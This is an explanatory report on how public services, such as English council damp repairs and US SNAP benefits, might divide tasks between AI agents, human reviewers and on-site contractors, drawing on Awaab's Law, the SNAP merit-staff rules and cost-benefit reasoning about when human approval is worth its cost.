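# Dividing public-sector work between AI agents, human reviewers and on-site contractors

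## What are the three layers?

Public services have long divided their work between officials who decide cases and outside firms that do physical jobs. Some governments are now adding AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to plan steps and use tools or records to complete a task. A service that combined all of these would have three layers. AI agents would deal with citizens and move cases along, public employees would approve or audit what the agents do, and contractors would go out to inspect, examine, repair or install. The full arrangement is still a proposal. Most of the relevant evidence comes from services that use two of the layers, or from an older form of all three in which a call centre or web form does the agent's work.

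### A report of damp

Suppose a tenant in a council flat in England writes to her landlord late on a Sunday to report that black mould has spread across her son's bedroom wall and that he has been coughing for a month. An AI agent replies at once, asking whether water is coming in and who sleeps in the room. It checks her tenancy record, finds that she reported the same wall last winter, and prepares a file with her photographs and a suggested priority. On Monday morning a housing official reads the file and decides how urgent the case is and what the tenant is entitled to, which might include a temporary move as well as a repair. A contractor then visits with a moisture meter, traces the damp to a cracked downpipe, replaces the pipe and treats the wall. A few weeks later, someone who did none of this work checks that the wall is dry and that the council handled the case correctly.

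Mistakes about urgency in such cases can be fatal. In November 2022 a coroner ruled that two-year-old Awaab Ishak had died as a direct result of prolonged exposure to mould in a Rochdale housing association flat, after the landlord failed to deal with the disrepair, according to Inside Housing's *London council sees 200% increase in demand for repairs in five months*.

A council can run most of this chain without any AI. Inside Housing's *Council creates IT system solely dedicated to damp and mould* describes how Kirklees Council in the north of England, which owns more than 21,000 homes, rebuilt its damp service after that ruling. Officers at a single point of contact took every call about damp. Surveyors used video calls to decide whether a home needed a visit, and decorators and a mould treatment contractor did the work. In August 2023 the council still had 1,717 jobs waiting. It also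 could not bring the contractor's records into its own system as it had wanted, so it gave some officers access to the contractor's data through a separate portal. The handover, the passing of a case and its information from one layer to another, was already awkward between people.

The layers differ in what each is able and allowed to do. The AI agent can reply at any hour and search records quickly, but it cannot physically inspect a home. The on-site contractor, a firm or person outside government, can inspect the home and may well know more about it than anyone at the council, but has no power to commit public money. One Hackney tenant told Inside Housing, for *Vulnerable tenant living in mouldy council flat in east London*, that the repairs contractor had called conditions in her flat "extremely dangerous" and that the council would not approve the money for major renovation. The council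 replied that it had booked the repairs. This is one account of a disputed case, but it illustrates the role of the middle layer, where someone with public authority has to commit the council to acting on a finding. In the three-layer design, that person is often also the human reviewer, a public employee who checks an AI agent's work before or after it takes effect.

### Agents, chatbots and rule-based bots

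"AI" covers very different kinds of software, and what a reviewer can check depends on the kind. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) sort government systems into five types, separating two types only where the technical difference matters to a public value such as transparency or accountability. The right-hand column below applies their types to the damp case.

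| Type | What sets it apart | A version for damp reports |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People write the rules | A web form marks a report urgent if the tenant ticks "child under five" |
| Glass-box | It learns rules from data, and experts can read them | A simple statistical model scores homes by age and past repairs |
| Black-box | It learns rules that even experts cannot usefully read | A neural network grades mould from photographs |
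| General-purpose | Its developer, often an outside firm, trains it for broad use, and the council adapts it | A chatbot built on a large language model answers questions about damp |
| Agentic | It takes a series of actions towards a goal | An agent opens a case, searches records and requests a visit |

A rule-based bot belongs in the top row. It follows fixed instructions on structured data and exercises no judgement, so a bot that searches for the word "mould" may not help a tenant who types that her wall "has gone furry". Such software can be unsafe even though its rules are readable. Rystrøm and colleagues point to benefit-eligibility platforms in Florida, Texas and California, which typically failed because somebody had coded the rules wrongly.

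"Chatbot" is harder to define, because it refers to the window a citizen types into, whatever software runs behind it. Over the past decade, that software has moved from scripted conversation trees to language models and, lately, to agents. Estonia's Bürokratt has kept its name through part of this change. It began as a hand-coded chatbot, and its developers are now adding a language model that can query the state's databases. Whether the software can change anything is a more useful test than the label. An agent can alter a council record, send an order or commit somebody's time, while a chatbot that only answers questions can't.

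### Two kinds of review

Under prior approval, nothing takes effect until a person agrees, so the agent's suggested priority stays a suggestion until the official signs it off on Monday. After-the-fact audit checks completed cases, usually a sample, to measure and correct errors. If the council relied on audit alone, the agent's priority would take effect on Sunday night, the contractor would have the job within seconds, and an official might check one closed case in fifty at the end of the month.

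Prior approval can stop an error before it reaches the tenant, but it makes every tenant wait for an official, even when the agent is right. Audit does not delay the tenant, and it gives the council an estimate of how often the agent errs. It does little for a boy whose case the agent misjudged, since he has already spent the month beside the mould and a one-in-fifty sample will probably miss his case. A service can use both. In the damp example, the official approves the priority in advance and the last check is an audit.

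Organisations that already use agents seem to reserve prior approval for steps they cannot undo. Hickok, Iida and colleagues interviewed 25 companies and public bodies for *Agentic AI in organisations*, a report published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in September 2026. According to a Korean-language summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), none said it had given an agent unrestricted autonomy, and the most common arrangement was for a person to approve irreversible actions such as making payments or deleting data. The interviewers had approached 74 organisations, and nine of the 25 that agreed were Japanese. They took no measurements, so the finding covers only what willing organisations say they do.

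A council cannot supervise an agent in the same way as a chatbot. A chatbot only writes replies, so an official can check all its work by reading each reply before it goes out or the transcripts afterwards. An agent's message to a tenant may be the last of half a dozen actions in several systems. Suppose the agent matches the tenant's report to the wrong earlier case, one that a surveyor closed as harmless condensation, and lowers the priority to fit. It then places a routine order in the contractor's booking system and tells the tenant, politely and accurately, that someone will come in six weeks. An official who reviews only the message will find nothing wrong with it.

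Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that findings about the accountability of chatbots, where a person can review each output, do not transfer to agents that act across systems without review at each step, because oversight has to happen at a different point. They want officials to be able to watch and interrupt an agent while it is running. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, similarly criticizes the use of a reviewer who appears only at the end of a chain, after other people have set the system's objectives and constraints.

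This reasoning is based on how the systems work, and so far there is little fieldwork to support it. Rystrøm and colleagues coded 91 highly cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025 and found none that studied an agentic system empirically, though they acknowledge that choosing papers by citations works against recent ones. Fifty of the 91 gave too little detail to show which type of system they had studied. Much of the research on human reviewers therefore concerns risk scores and yes-or-no recommendations, and applying it to agents requires extrapolation.

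The argument applies only to agents that run without review at each step. A council can let the agent read records and draft a file, but require an official to approve the priority and the work order before they take effect. It can also show the official which earlier case the agent relied on. This makes the process somewhat slower but allows someone to inspect the decision.

### How discretion moved, and how repairs left the council

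Discretion is an official's lawful power to choose between outcomes that the rules leave open. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky famously argued that front-line staff such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect make public policy through their everyday use of discretion, because they have more cases than they have time for and work under rules that do not settle what to do. A housing officer who decides over the telephone that "a bit of mould" can wait until spring is making policy in Lipsky's sense, whatever the council's written standard.

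In 2002 two Dutch scholars, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, described how computers had changed officials' discretion. Officials first moved from paper to on-screen forms, which narrowed their choices. In some large agencies, software then took over routine decisions altogether, and discretion passed to the people who designed the system. Rystrøm and colleagues use this account to explain hand-coded systems, in which the software contains a choice that officials once made case by case. For example, whoever included a question about children under five on the damp form, but none about asthma, made that choice for every tenant in the borough.

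Agents fit neither account very well. When an agent reads a rambling message and rates it "routine", no official has exercised judgement, and no designer wrote a rule for that message. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that agents may spread discretionary power away from human decision-makers. In the damp example, the official who settles priority and entitlement is there partly to take that power back. The law also limits how much of this power an agency may give away.

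Contractors came into public services separately. In Britain, the Local Government, Planning and Land Act 1980 made councils compete with private firms for much of their own building and maintenance work, and the Local Government Act 1988 extended compulsory tendering to services such as refuse collection and cleaning. Parliament later ended the compulsion, but contracting out remained common. Councils therefore have decades of experience, good and bad, in ordering and checking contractors' repairs, but very little in letting software place the orders.

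### Who proposes government by agents

The most ambitious proposal so far is *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Global Government Technology Centre Berlin, which GovTech Campus Deutschland and the World Economic Forum launched in 2024. *The Agentic State* describes a citizen who says only that a storm has damaged her house. An agent then files the insurance claim, applies for relief funds and schedules inspections, connecting banks, insurers, construction firms and government agencies in one process. This is close to the damp example, but a large difference is that Ilves and colleagues would let agents decide routine cases themselves. Civil servants would manage exceptions, oversee high-value decisions and set the agents' targets.

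One of the illustrative targets that Ilves and colleagues set for an imagined agent is to process routine benefit claims with over 97 per cent accuracy. At exactly 97 per cent, an agency with 100,000 claims would get 3,000 wrong. Their design and a more cautious one differ mainly over whether such an agency needs a person in every case or only in the difficult ones. Ilves and colleagues leave this open, asking when human review becomes a costly habit, whether a citizen's "right to a human" should be absolute, and at what point an agent's output counts as a legitimate public act. They exclude AI safety and governance from the paper's scope.

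Officials from several governments have since taken up the subject more warily. In *Governing with agentic AI*, posted on 25 September 2026, the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026) wrote that agents could bring real value to public services but that their capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to govern them. The group describes an agentic system as one in which a person sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step. Taken literally, that gives people a smaller role than in the damp example, where the official decides an individual case. But the group was describing the technology, and has only begun to work out what good practice would be. The views are its members' own and not the OECD's official position.

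### Does any government run all three?

A limited search found no government that runs all three layers as one design, though a council could have assembled such a service without announcing it. AI itself is common in government. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of 36 member countries use it in at least one area of government, but also that many pilots have little potential to scale.

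The United Arab Emirates has the boldest plan. It intends to convert half of federal operations, services and tasks to agentic AI within two years, under the motto "human leads, AI enables", according to WAM's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026). Its first agents, launched in May 2026, look more modest. The customer service agent supplies information to human staff, who still deal with the public, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). Officials have also chosen facilities management and maintenance as areas for the project, according to Zawya's *UAE Government holds agentic AI workshop with participation of 50 federal entities*. This could one day bring agents and repair firms into the same process.

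Agents already complete transactions in at least two live services. Abu Dhabi's TAMM AutoGov renews disability cards and trade licences before they expire, and Ukraine's Diia.AI delivers income certificates that citizens request in a chat, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. Neither job requires a home visit, so these services provide little evidence about the contractor's layer.

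In housing, the pieces exist separately. In the trade article *AI phone system handles tenant repairs for housing providers*, Loc (2026) describes an out-of-hours telephone line that a British company has launched for councils and housing associations. It takes repair calls, gives safety advice and forwards each report to an on-call team within seconds. This covers the first step in the damp example and leaves the rest to people. Platform Housing Group, a housing association with 50,000 homes, has gone further in combining software with visits, though it used a predictive model rather than an agent. Youde, in *Is AI a quickstep to better services?*, reports that the model identified 556 tenants who had had no contact with their landlord for a year. An automated call reached 161 of them, and 39 of those asked to hear from a member of staff. The association sent its own neighbourhood officers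 to knock on the doors of the other 395.

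## How can an agency decide who does each task?

Platform Housing Group gave the first round of calls to software and the door-knocking to its own officers. A council that wanted the full damp service would have to make a dozen such choices, and a rule such as "software handles reports and staff handle decisions" is too broad to settle most of them. Reading a tenant's message, searching her repair history and lowering her priority could all count as handling a report, but only the last, if done badly, leaves a child sleeping beside mould for another month.

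### Breaking the service into tasks

This method starts with a list of tasks, each small enough for one layer to complete. A good place to divide the work is wherever a step takes effect outside the agency's own files, such as when a message goes out, a contractor receives an order or a case closes. It also helps to separate steps whose errors do different amounts of harm. For example, deciding how soon a visit must happen is better kept separate from booking it, even if both may be done on the same screen, because a wrong priority can do far more harm than a wrong booking, which takes a phone call to fix.

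The agency can then judge each task by whether someone must be physically present, how much discretion it involves, how serious and reversible an error would be, how easily someone else can check the result, and how often the task comes up.

The need for physical presence is the simplest of these to judge, but an agency should ask separately whether it needs someone on site to gather information and whether it needs someone there to carry out the work. Replacing a downpipe requires a person on site, but a photograph may be enough to find out what is wrong. The British government's guidance for social landlords, *Awaab's Law* (2025), gives the example of a tenant who sends a video of a broken front-door lock. The landlord concludes from the video that the case is an emergency and sends a contractor the same day.

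It is harder to see from a flow chart which tasks need discretion. Unlike checking a caller's name against the tenancy record, deciding whether a family should move out while the wall dries may have no single right answer, and somebody has to be able to give the family reasons. An official should do tasks like this by default, and for some of them the law requires it.

Severity and reversibility go together, because what matters is the harm that remains after the agency has corrected a mistake. If an agent books a visit for Tuesday instead of Wednesday, the council can fix it within hours, but it cannot undo the harm to someone who has breathed mould for a month.

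How much a human reviewer can contribute depends on how easily she can check the agent's work. If the agent writes that the tenant reported mould on the same wall in January, she can check the January record. If it writes that there are no earlier reports, she would have to repeat the search to be sure. If it calls the mould "routine", the file may contain nothing to compare that judgement with, and in that case her approval adds little protection. The agency would do better to change the task first, for instance by making the agent list the facts behind the rating.

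How often a task occurs affects whether software is worth building for it. A frequent task also produces enough finished cases to measure how often the agent errs, but a single flaw can affect many people.

An agency should not add these judgements up into a total, because the need for physical presence or discretion can rule out an agent on its own. A task that needs someone on site goes to a contractor even if it rarely occurs, and a high volume of cases does not justify letting an agent decide who must leave home. For the remaining tasks, the amount of review should depend on how serious an error would be and how easy the agent's work is to check.

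### Scoring 70 functions of government

*Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026), by the World Economic Forum with the consultancy Capgemini, is the largest exercise of this kind, and its method is roughly to add up scores. It tries to show governments where to start with agents by scoring 70 "functions", which are recurring activities that cut across departments and contain several workflows each. For example, eligibility assessment is one function, whether the applicant wants housing, schooling or a benefit.

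Experts scored every function from one to four on nine criteria. Three make up its "potential": whether software can do the work or it needs human judgement, discretion or physical presence; whether it needs an agent or something simpler would do; and how much volume or strategic impact it has. The other six make up its "complexity". Half of the complexity score comes from the state of the data, the difficulty of connecting systems and the likely resistance of staff, and half from ethical threat, the consequences of error and the sensitivity of the information. Readiness is potential minus complexity. A result above 1.5 counts as high, 1.0 to 1.5 as medium, and less than 1.0 as low.

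Of the 70 functions, ten rated high for readiness, 25 medium and 35 low. Cybersecurity monitoring ranked first and employee performance management last. A case of damp could pass through at least six of the functions, and the readiness scores for those six, calculated from the published components, differ widely.

| Function | Potential | Complexity | Readiness | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public information and guidance | 4.00 | 1.83 | 2.17 | 2 |
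| Service appointments and queues | 3.33 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4 |
| Case tracking and orchestration | 3.67 | 2.17 | 1.50 | 11 |
| Complaint intake and resolution | 3.00 | 2.17 | 0.83 | 39 |
| Infrastructure, asset and facility management | 2.33 | 1.83 | 0.50 | 50 |
| Eligibility assessment and verification | 3.00 | 3.17 | −0.17 | 61 |

The ranking is broadly sensible in putting work that presents or monitors information above work that decides what somebody gets. But the scores are expert estimates of typical conditions around the world, and nobody measured an agent doing the work. The main result, that half of all functions are suitable for at least phased adoption, is also fragile. Eight of the 35 functions that passed scored exactly 1.0, so one more point on any complexity criterion would have moved each of them into the low group. The World Economic Forum also writes that two-thirds of "public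 services" functions have high readiness, but its table puts only three of the 15 in the high group. The figure is right if the medium group is included.

A more serious problem is that subtracting risk from benefit lets a large benefit offset a large risk. Fraud detection has a risk score of 3.00 and archiving has 2.00, yet fraud detection ranks 13th and archiving 42nd, mostly because experts saw more potential in fraud detection. A government that followed the ranking in order would use agents for fraud detection before archiving. None of the nine criteria covers how easily an agent's work can be checked, so a function can score well even if nobody could tell when the agent had made a mistake.

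Scoring whole functions also hides the differences between the tasks inside them. "Authorization, licence issuance and suspension" has a single score, 1.33, although renewing an unchanged licence is clerical and suspending one may end somebody's livelihood. "Tender preparation and awarding" ranks sixth, which is reasonable for assembling the documents but much less reasonable for choosing which firm gets public money. A function's score can also be too low for some of its tasks. "Complaint intake and resolution" falls in the low group because resolving a complaint is hard, even though recording and acknowledging one is easy.

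The World Economic Forum partly accepts this, noting that functions with low readiness may contain smaller processes that suit an agent. Its case studies mostly describe tasks rather than whole functions. For example, Germany's digital ministry has a system for large construction permits that structures the application, matches its facts to the relevant law and drafts a decision, with people overseeing the result. The ministry did not have to decide whether permitting as a whole was ready for agents.

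An agency has to assess individual tasks to decide who does each one, but scoring whole functions can still help a government choose which services to examine first. It also shows connections that a list of tasks for one service would miss, such as the dependence of almost everything else on good data and reliable identity checks.

### When is prior approval worth its cost?

Once an agency has decided that an AI agent can do a task, it can use a small calculation to make an initial judgment about whether an official should approve each result before it takes effect.

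Let *e* be the agent's error rate and *L* the average harm from an error that nobody catches. Without review, the expected harm per case is *e* × *L*. With prior approval, the reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors, the detection rate, and each review costs *c*. The harm falls by *d* × *e* × *L*, so prior approval pays if

***d* × *e* × *L* > *c***

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent errs in 4 per cent of cases, an uncaught error does $500 of harm, and a review costs $6, which is about ten minutes of an official's time at $36 an hour. Without review, the expected harm is $20 a case. Review is worth its cost if the reviewer catches half of the errors, which prevents $10 of harm a case, but not if the reviewer catches only a quarter, which prevents $5.

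Reviewers also make wrong overrides, changing correct outputs into incorrect ones. If they do this to 1 per cent of the agent's correct outputs, and each wrong override costs $500, the loss per case is 0.96 × 0.01 × $500, or $4.80. Review then costs more than it saves, even at the higher detection rate.

| Per case (illustrative) | Reviewer catches 50% of errors | Reviewer catches 25% of errors |
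|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $10.00 | $5.00 |
| Cost of review | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Net gain before wrong overrides | $4.00 | −$1.00 |
| Cost of wrong overrides | $4.80 | $4.80 |
| Net gain after wrong overrides | −$0.80 | −$5.80 |

With these numbers, a reviewer is worth paying for only if they catch more than 30 per cent of errors, or more than 54 per cent once the calculation includes wrong overrides. An agency therefore can't assume that human review makes the process safer, and has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch and how often they override correct decisions.

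The result is quite sensitive to how much harm an error does. If each error, by agent or reviewer, costs $5,000 instead of $500, a reviewer who catches half of the agent's errors brings a net gain of $46 a case. The kind of error reviewers make also matters. If their wrong overrides only send a contractor on a needless $100 visit, the loss from those overrides falls from $4.80 to 96 cents a case, and review is again worth its cost at a 50 per cent detection rate. A better agent weakens the case for having a reviewer check every case, because at an agent error rate of 2 per cent the same reviewer prevents only $5 of harm a case for the same $6.

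Two of the inputs are easy to get wrong. The cost of review has to include the citizen's wait as well as the official's time. *L* should count only the harm that approval would prevent and a later correction would not. *L* is close to zero for a misspelt name, so audit is probably enough, but it includes nearly all of the harm from a missed gas leak.

### What the calculation leaves out

Some rights apply regardless of cost. Under the rules for damp in English social housing, a tenant can ask for a physical inspection while a standard investigation is still open, and the landlord must then carry one out. A council would have to send someone even if it could show that photographs give the right answer 99 times in 100 at a tenth of the cost.

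A small sample of errors can miss the rare disasters that cause most of the harm. Suppose that out of 10,000 errors, 9,999 do $100 of harm each and one does $4 million. The average is about $500, as in the example. But a council that studied a few hundred of these errors would almost certainly miss the $4 million one, put the average at $100 and wrongly conclude from its data that prior approval prevents only $2 of harm for every $6 spent on it.

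The formula also counts each case separately. Officials make scattered mistakes, but an agent that takes "damp patch" to mean condensation may do so for every tenant who uses the phrase, all winter. When the council notices, it owes thousands of visits at once, more than its contractors can make, so the total harm is greater than the sum of the separate delays. Reviewers who see one plausible file at a time may never notice the pattern. If one does, the council can correct every similar case, which makes that catch worth far more than $500.

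The average can also hide who is harmed. An error rate of 4 per cent might mean 3 per cent for nine-tenths of tenants and 13 per cent for the remaining tenth, who write in a second language. At a 50 per cent detection rate, and before subtracting the harm from wrong overrides, review would prevent $7.50 of harm per case in the larger group and $32.50 in the smaller one. The council may not know about this difference, because agencies tend to learn about errors from complaints and repeat calls, and an unreported error looks the same as a success. Calculating these figures separately for each group helps, provided the agency looks for errors among people who did not report any.

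The test is most useful for frequent tasks with modest, fairly even harms. For other tasks, it can support a decision to review, but a failed test isn't a good enough reason to drop a review.

### Awaab's Law

For damp in English social housing, the law also sets a time limit for each stage. Awaab's Law, named after the two-year-old who died in Rochdale, adds deadlines to almost every social tenancy, and a tenant can sue for breach of contract if the landlord misses one. The deadlines are in *The Hazards in Social Housing (Prescribed Requirements) (England) Regulations 2025*, which took effect on 27 October 2025 for emergencies and for serious damp and mould. On 30 November 2026 the government extended them to other dangers, including excess cold, faulty electrics, fire and falls (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, *Social tenants get stronger protections from unsafe homes*,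 2026).

The response depends on how the landlord classifies the case. An emergency hazard is one that a reasonable landlord, knowing the tenant's circumstances, would make safe within 24 hours. *Awaab's Law Phase 2* (2026), by the law firm Shakespeare Martineau, defines a significant hazard as one that such a landlord would make safe within 15 working days but not within 24 hours. Staff shortages and tight budgets do not lower that standard. Another firm, Bevan Brittan, notes that these deadlines don't cover a problem that no reasonable landlord could make safe within 15 working days, such as one needing large structural work, though other laws may still require the repair.

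In an emergency, the landlord has 24 hours to investigate and make the home safe. For a significant hazard, it has ten working days to investigate and five more to make the home safe. If the tenant in the damp example wrote on a Sunday and there were no bank holidays, the council would have to finish investigating by the second Friday after that and make the room safe by the third. The agent mistakenly offered her an appointment six weeks away, which would miss both deadlines.

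However, her case may well be an emergency. The 2025 guidance gives the example of damp that is worst in a child's bedroom and has affected the child's asthma, and says a reasonable landlord would probably treat it as an emergency. A boy who has coughed for a month beside a mouldy wall is in a similar position. The 24 hours start when the landlord has reasonable grounds to believe there is an emergency, and they include nights and weekends. Under the guidance, a tenant who mentions a problem to a council maintenance worker has notified the council, so it would be hard to argue that a message to the council's reporting line doesn't count as notice just because software received it. If she wrote at ten on Sunday night and an official opened the file at nine on Monday, 11 of the 24 hours would already have passed.

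This is a reason to divide the priority decision in two. The agent could raise a case to an emergency by itself and immediately alert the on-call official and the contractor, but only an official could lower a case's priority or rule it out. Missing an emergency is much worse than making a needless visit. If a needless night visit costs $200 and a missed emergency does $20,000 of harm (again, illustrative figures), a visit is worth making whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 1 per cent. In practice, the council would have to set the threshold higher because contractors are scarce at night. A case that the agent wrongly left for the morning would still lose those 11 hours, so the council should test the agent most thoroughly on emergencies it might miss.

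### The damp case, task by task

The table applies the method to the whole case. The division of work is a proposal. The time limits are those of Awaab's Law.

| Task | What settles it | Who does it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the report; ask about leaks, health and who sleeps in the room | High volume, little discretion | Agent; officials audit a sample | None, but the report can start the clock |
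| Search records and prepare the file | High volume; omissions are hard to spot | Agent, showing each record it used; auditors repeat some searches | None of its own |
| Raise a possible emergency | A miss may be irreversible; a false alarm costs a visit | Agent, without waiting for approval | 24 hours to investigate and make safe |
| Give a lower priority, or rule the case out | Discretion, serious harm, hard to check from the file | Official, with the agent's suggestion | None of its own; ten working days to investigate are running |
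| Book the visit | High volume, easy to check and undo | Agent, which must accept a request for an in-person inspection | Early enough for the investigation |
| Inspect the wall and trace the damp | Physical presence, expertise | Contractor | Ten working days; 24 hours in an emergency |
| Approve the spending and the work order | Commits public money | Official | Early enough for the safety work |
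| Write to the tenant with the findings | Easy to check against the contractor's report | Agent drafts; official approves | Three working days after the investigation, unless all the work is complete by then |
| Treat the mould and make the room safe | Physical presence | Contractor | Five working days after the investigation; 24 hours in an emergency |
| Arrange a temporary move | Discretion over what suits the family | Official | Applies if the safety work will be late |
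| Replace the downpipe | Physical presence | Contractor | Start within five working days or, if that is impracticable, within 12 weeks |
| Tell the tenant about dates and progress | High volume, easy to correct | Agent | Until the work is complete |
| Check that the wall is dry | Physical presence, independence from the repairer | Council surveyor or a second contractor | No fixed limit |
| Check how the council handled the case | Judgement about the whole record | Human reviewer who did not work on it | No fixed limit |
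| Answer a complaint | Discretion; the agent may be at fault | Official | Separate complaints rules |

Several rows are less clear-cut than they look. Preparing the file has legal consequences, even though it seems clerical, because a landlord's liability depends on what it knows, or "reasonably ought to have" known, about the tenant's health. If the council holds a note of the boy's asthma and the agent fails to find it, the council can't claim it didn't know. Under the 2025 guidance, landlords should also generally accept what tenants say about their health without medical proof, so the agent should not ask for a doctor's letter before it passes the case on.

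The official who approves the spending has limited discretion. Under the 2025 regulations, a competent investigator, meaning a person with the skills and experience to recognize a hazard, must establish whether there is one and, if possible, what work it needs. In the table, the contractor has this role. The duty to do the safety work then ends early only in narrow circumstances, such as when a later investigation finds no hazard. An official who thinks the contractor has exaggerated should therefore order a second inspection, because reducing the work without one would leave the council in breach. For the temporary move, the official can decide only what accommodation is suitable, because the family is entitled to suitable accommodation at the council's expense once it is clear that the council cannot make the home safe in time.

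An agent could record and acknowledge a complaint, but an official should answer it, since the tenant may be objecting to the agent's own rating. If the answer does not satisfy her, she can go to the Housing Ombudsman, which investigates landlords that failed to identify a potential hazard or took unreasonably long to look into one, according to its *Awaab's Law and hazards support guide*. This helps only tenants who pursue a complaint, so the auditor's sample should include closed cases in which the agent or an official ruled out a hazard and the tenant never wrote again.

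## Which tasks must stay with public officials by law?

In the damp case, officials keep the decisions about priority, spending and complaints mainly because software would be a poor choice for them. In some other services, the law specifies which decisions officials must make. These rules are unusually detailed for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, which helps low-income American households buy groceries. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees SNAP and the states run it. SNAP's rules already divide tasks between software, contractors and civil servants. However, the contractors answer telephones and handle documents rather than visit homes, so the programme is a legal model for only part of a three-layer service.

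### The merit-staff rule

The Food and Nutrition Act and a federal regulation require states to use merit employees for "certification". A merit employee is someone a public body hired through a system that selects people for ability rather than political connections. Certification includes interviewing applicants, deciding whether a household qualifies for benefits and how much it should receive, and making any change to a case that could affect either decision.

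The USDA Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency in charge of SNAP, defends this rule by pointing to what happened when states let contractors work on certification. In *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024), a toolkit for states, it says that the federal government lost substantial sums and many applicants suffered. It blames "complex business processes with multiple handoffs" and outside staff who did not know the programme well enough. Indiana's contracted welfare system is a well-known example of such contracting.

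The toolkit covers all workers outside the merit system, including temporary staff, and groups tasks by what a state must do before it can assign them to these workers.

| What the state must do first | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| Notify the federal agency | Scan documents; run data matches; hand out blank forms; tell a household its case status, benefit amount or reason for denial |
| Notify the agency and get its approval | Schedule interviews; answer policy questions; screen for likely eligibility; help with an application; chase missing documents; take down a reported change |
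| Use merit staff only | Interview applicants; decide eligibility; act on a reported change; handle appeals and complaints about a particular case |

Whether a task belongs in the bottom row depends mostly on whether it can change what a household receives. A contractor may set up a three-way call with a tenant and her landlord to confirm the rent, but a merit worker has to process the figure. A contractor may also tell a caller why the state turned her down, but must pass her to a merit worker if she says the state got it wrong.

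Requirements are also stricter for work that involves contact with the public. Entering data from a mailed form requires only notice, but entering the same data while talking to the household requires approval. The agency is stricter about policy questions too, such as whether a car counts as an asset, because a contractor needs training to answer them correctly.

The toolkit is not legally binding, but the tasks in the bottom row are based on the Act and the regulation. The agency enforces the division through funding, and a state that uses contractors without approval or for reserved tasks may lose the federal share of the cost. To get approval, a state must explain how contractors will transfer calls to merit staff, how it will monitor their work and whether it will end up with fewer merit employees.

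This sanction has become weaker because the federal government now has less money to withhold. It used to pay half of states' administrative costs, but since 1 October 2026 states have had to pay 75 per cent, according to CBS News' *Farm Bill expires as Colorado families navigate SNAP changes*. The change also gives states more reason to look for cheaper ways of doing the work.

### Which software needs permission?

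The agency extended this approach to software in January 2024 and revised its guidance in February 2025. Under the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a state must report a "major change", generally at least 120 days ahead, if it wants a rule-based bot to do something its eligibility system or contractors may already do. The state needs approval before it starts using AI or any other advanced automation that the memo does not list.

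A state's request for approval must state the software's purpose, show how the state will reduce bias, and explain the likely effects on access to SNAP, privacy, security and the duties of merit staff. It must also describe how the state will monitor accuracy and how it could audit a single action by the software if a household appealed. If the plan goes beyond the regulations, the state also needs a waiver. If the plan conflicts with the Act, the state must run it as a demonstration project with an evaluation.

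The memo lists systems that the agency has already accepted as major changes. Its entries for Georgia, Illinois and Kentucky show several points where a case can pass to a merit worker.

| System | What the software does | When a merit worker takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia's virtual agents | Give case status; accept changes of address or household members | After a reported change, to review the case and make updates that need judgement |
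| Georgia's renewal bot | Fills in certain renewals and flags mismatches with existing records | In every case, to review it and renew the benefit |
| Illinois's report bot | Processes a periodic report if nothing has changed | If the report is incomplete or shows a change |
| Kentucky's virtual agent | Takes a periodic report by telephone and processes it if nothing has changed | If the report is incomplete or shows a change |
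| Kentucky's document scanner | Reads documents and uploads them | To assign the documents to a case |

Georgia's renewal bot works under prior approval, but the Illinois and Kentucky systems complete a periodic report alone if they find no change. Households use these reports to confirm or update their circumstances between renewals. Human review therefore depends on the software recognizing a change. If a caller in Kentucky says she has "the same job, just not as many hours" and the virtual agent records no change, her benefit may stay too low, and no merit worker will receive a task that might reveal the mistake.

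The memo's distinction between bots and AI is also less clear than its definitions suggest. It treats bots as purely rule-based and defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Yet the systems that need only notification include an Arizona voice agent that turns speech into text and a Kentucky document scanner, and such tools often use machine learning. The list also includes chatbots in Kentucky and Ohio without specifying whether they follow a script or use a language model. A state that replaced a scripted chatbot with an AI agent could not safely assume that the old notification still covered it, even if citizens saw the same chat window.

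Some bots do tasks that contractors are not allowed to do. In New Mexico, a bot registers an application in the eligibility system if the applicant is already in that system, while the toolkit forbids contractors to register any applications. In Texas, a bot compares SNAP cases with death records. If it finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, it updates the case to send a notice of adverse action, the letter warning a household that the state plans to cut or stop its benefits. The agency's description doesn't mention a merit worker at this step.

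SNAP allows the process of taking away a benefit to start without an official. This may be reasonable if the rule leaves nothing to judge, and an exact match with death records is easier to check than a contractor's opinion. But those records can be wrong, and a living person who misses the letter about the match could lose her food money.

### Do the SNAP rules still stand?

The merit rule was still in place in early October 2026, but the federal government has begun to let states test alternatives. In March 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the federal standards for merit systems, reversed 2024 guidance that had limited states to government staff in programmes like SNAP. It now advises that states may choose their own staffing method unless another law or regulation requires a particular one.

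It is unclear whether SNAP has such a law. The Food and Nutrition Act has its own merit clause, which suggests that OPM's advice changes nothing, but the clause relies on standards that OPM prescribes. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service told states in *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), a memo of 14 May, that it was still reviewing the question. Until it decides, a state that wants contractors to certify households can apply to run a demonstration project. The memo refers states to the 2024 toolkit for what contractors may do without such a project, so the three groups of tasks still apply.

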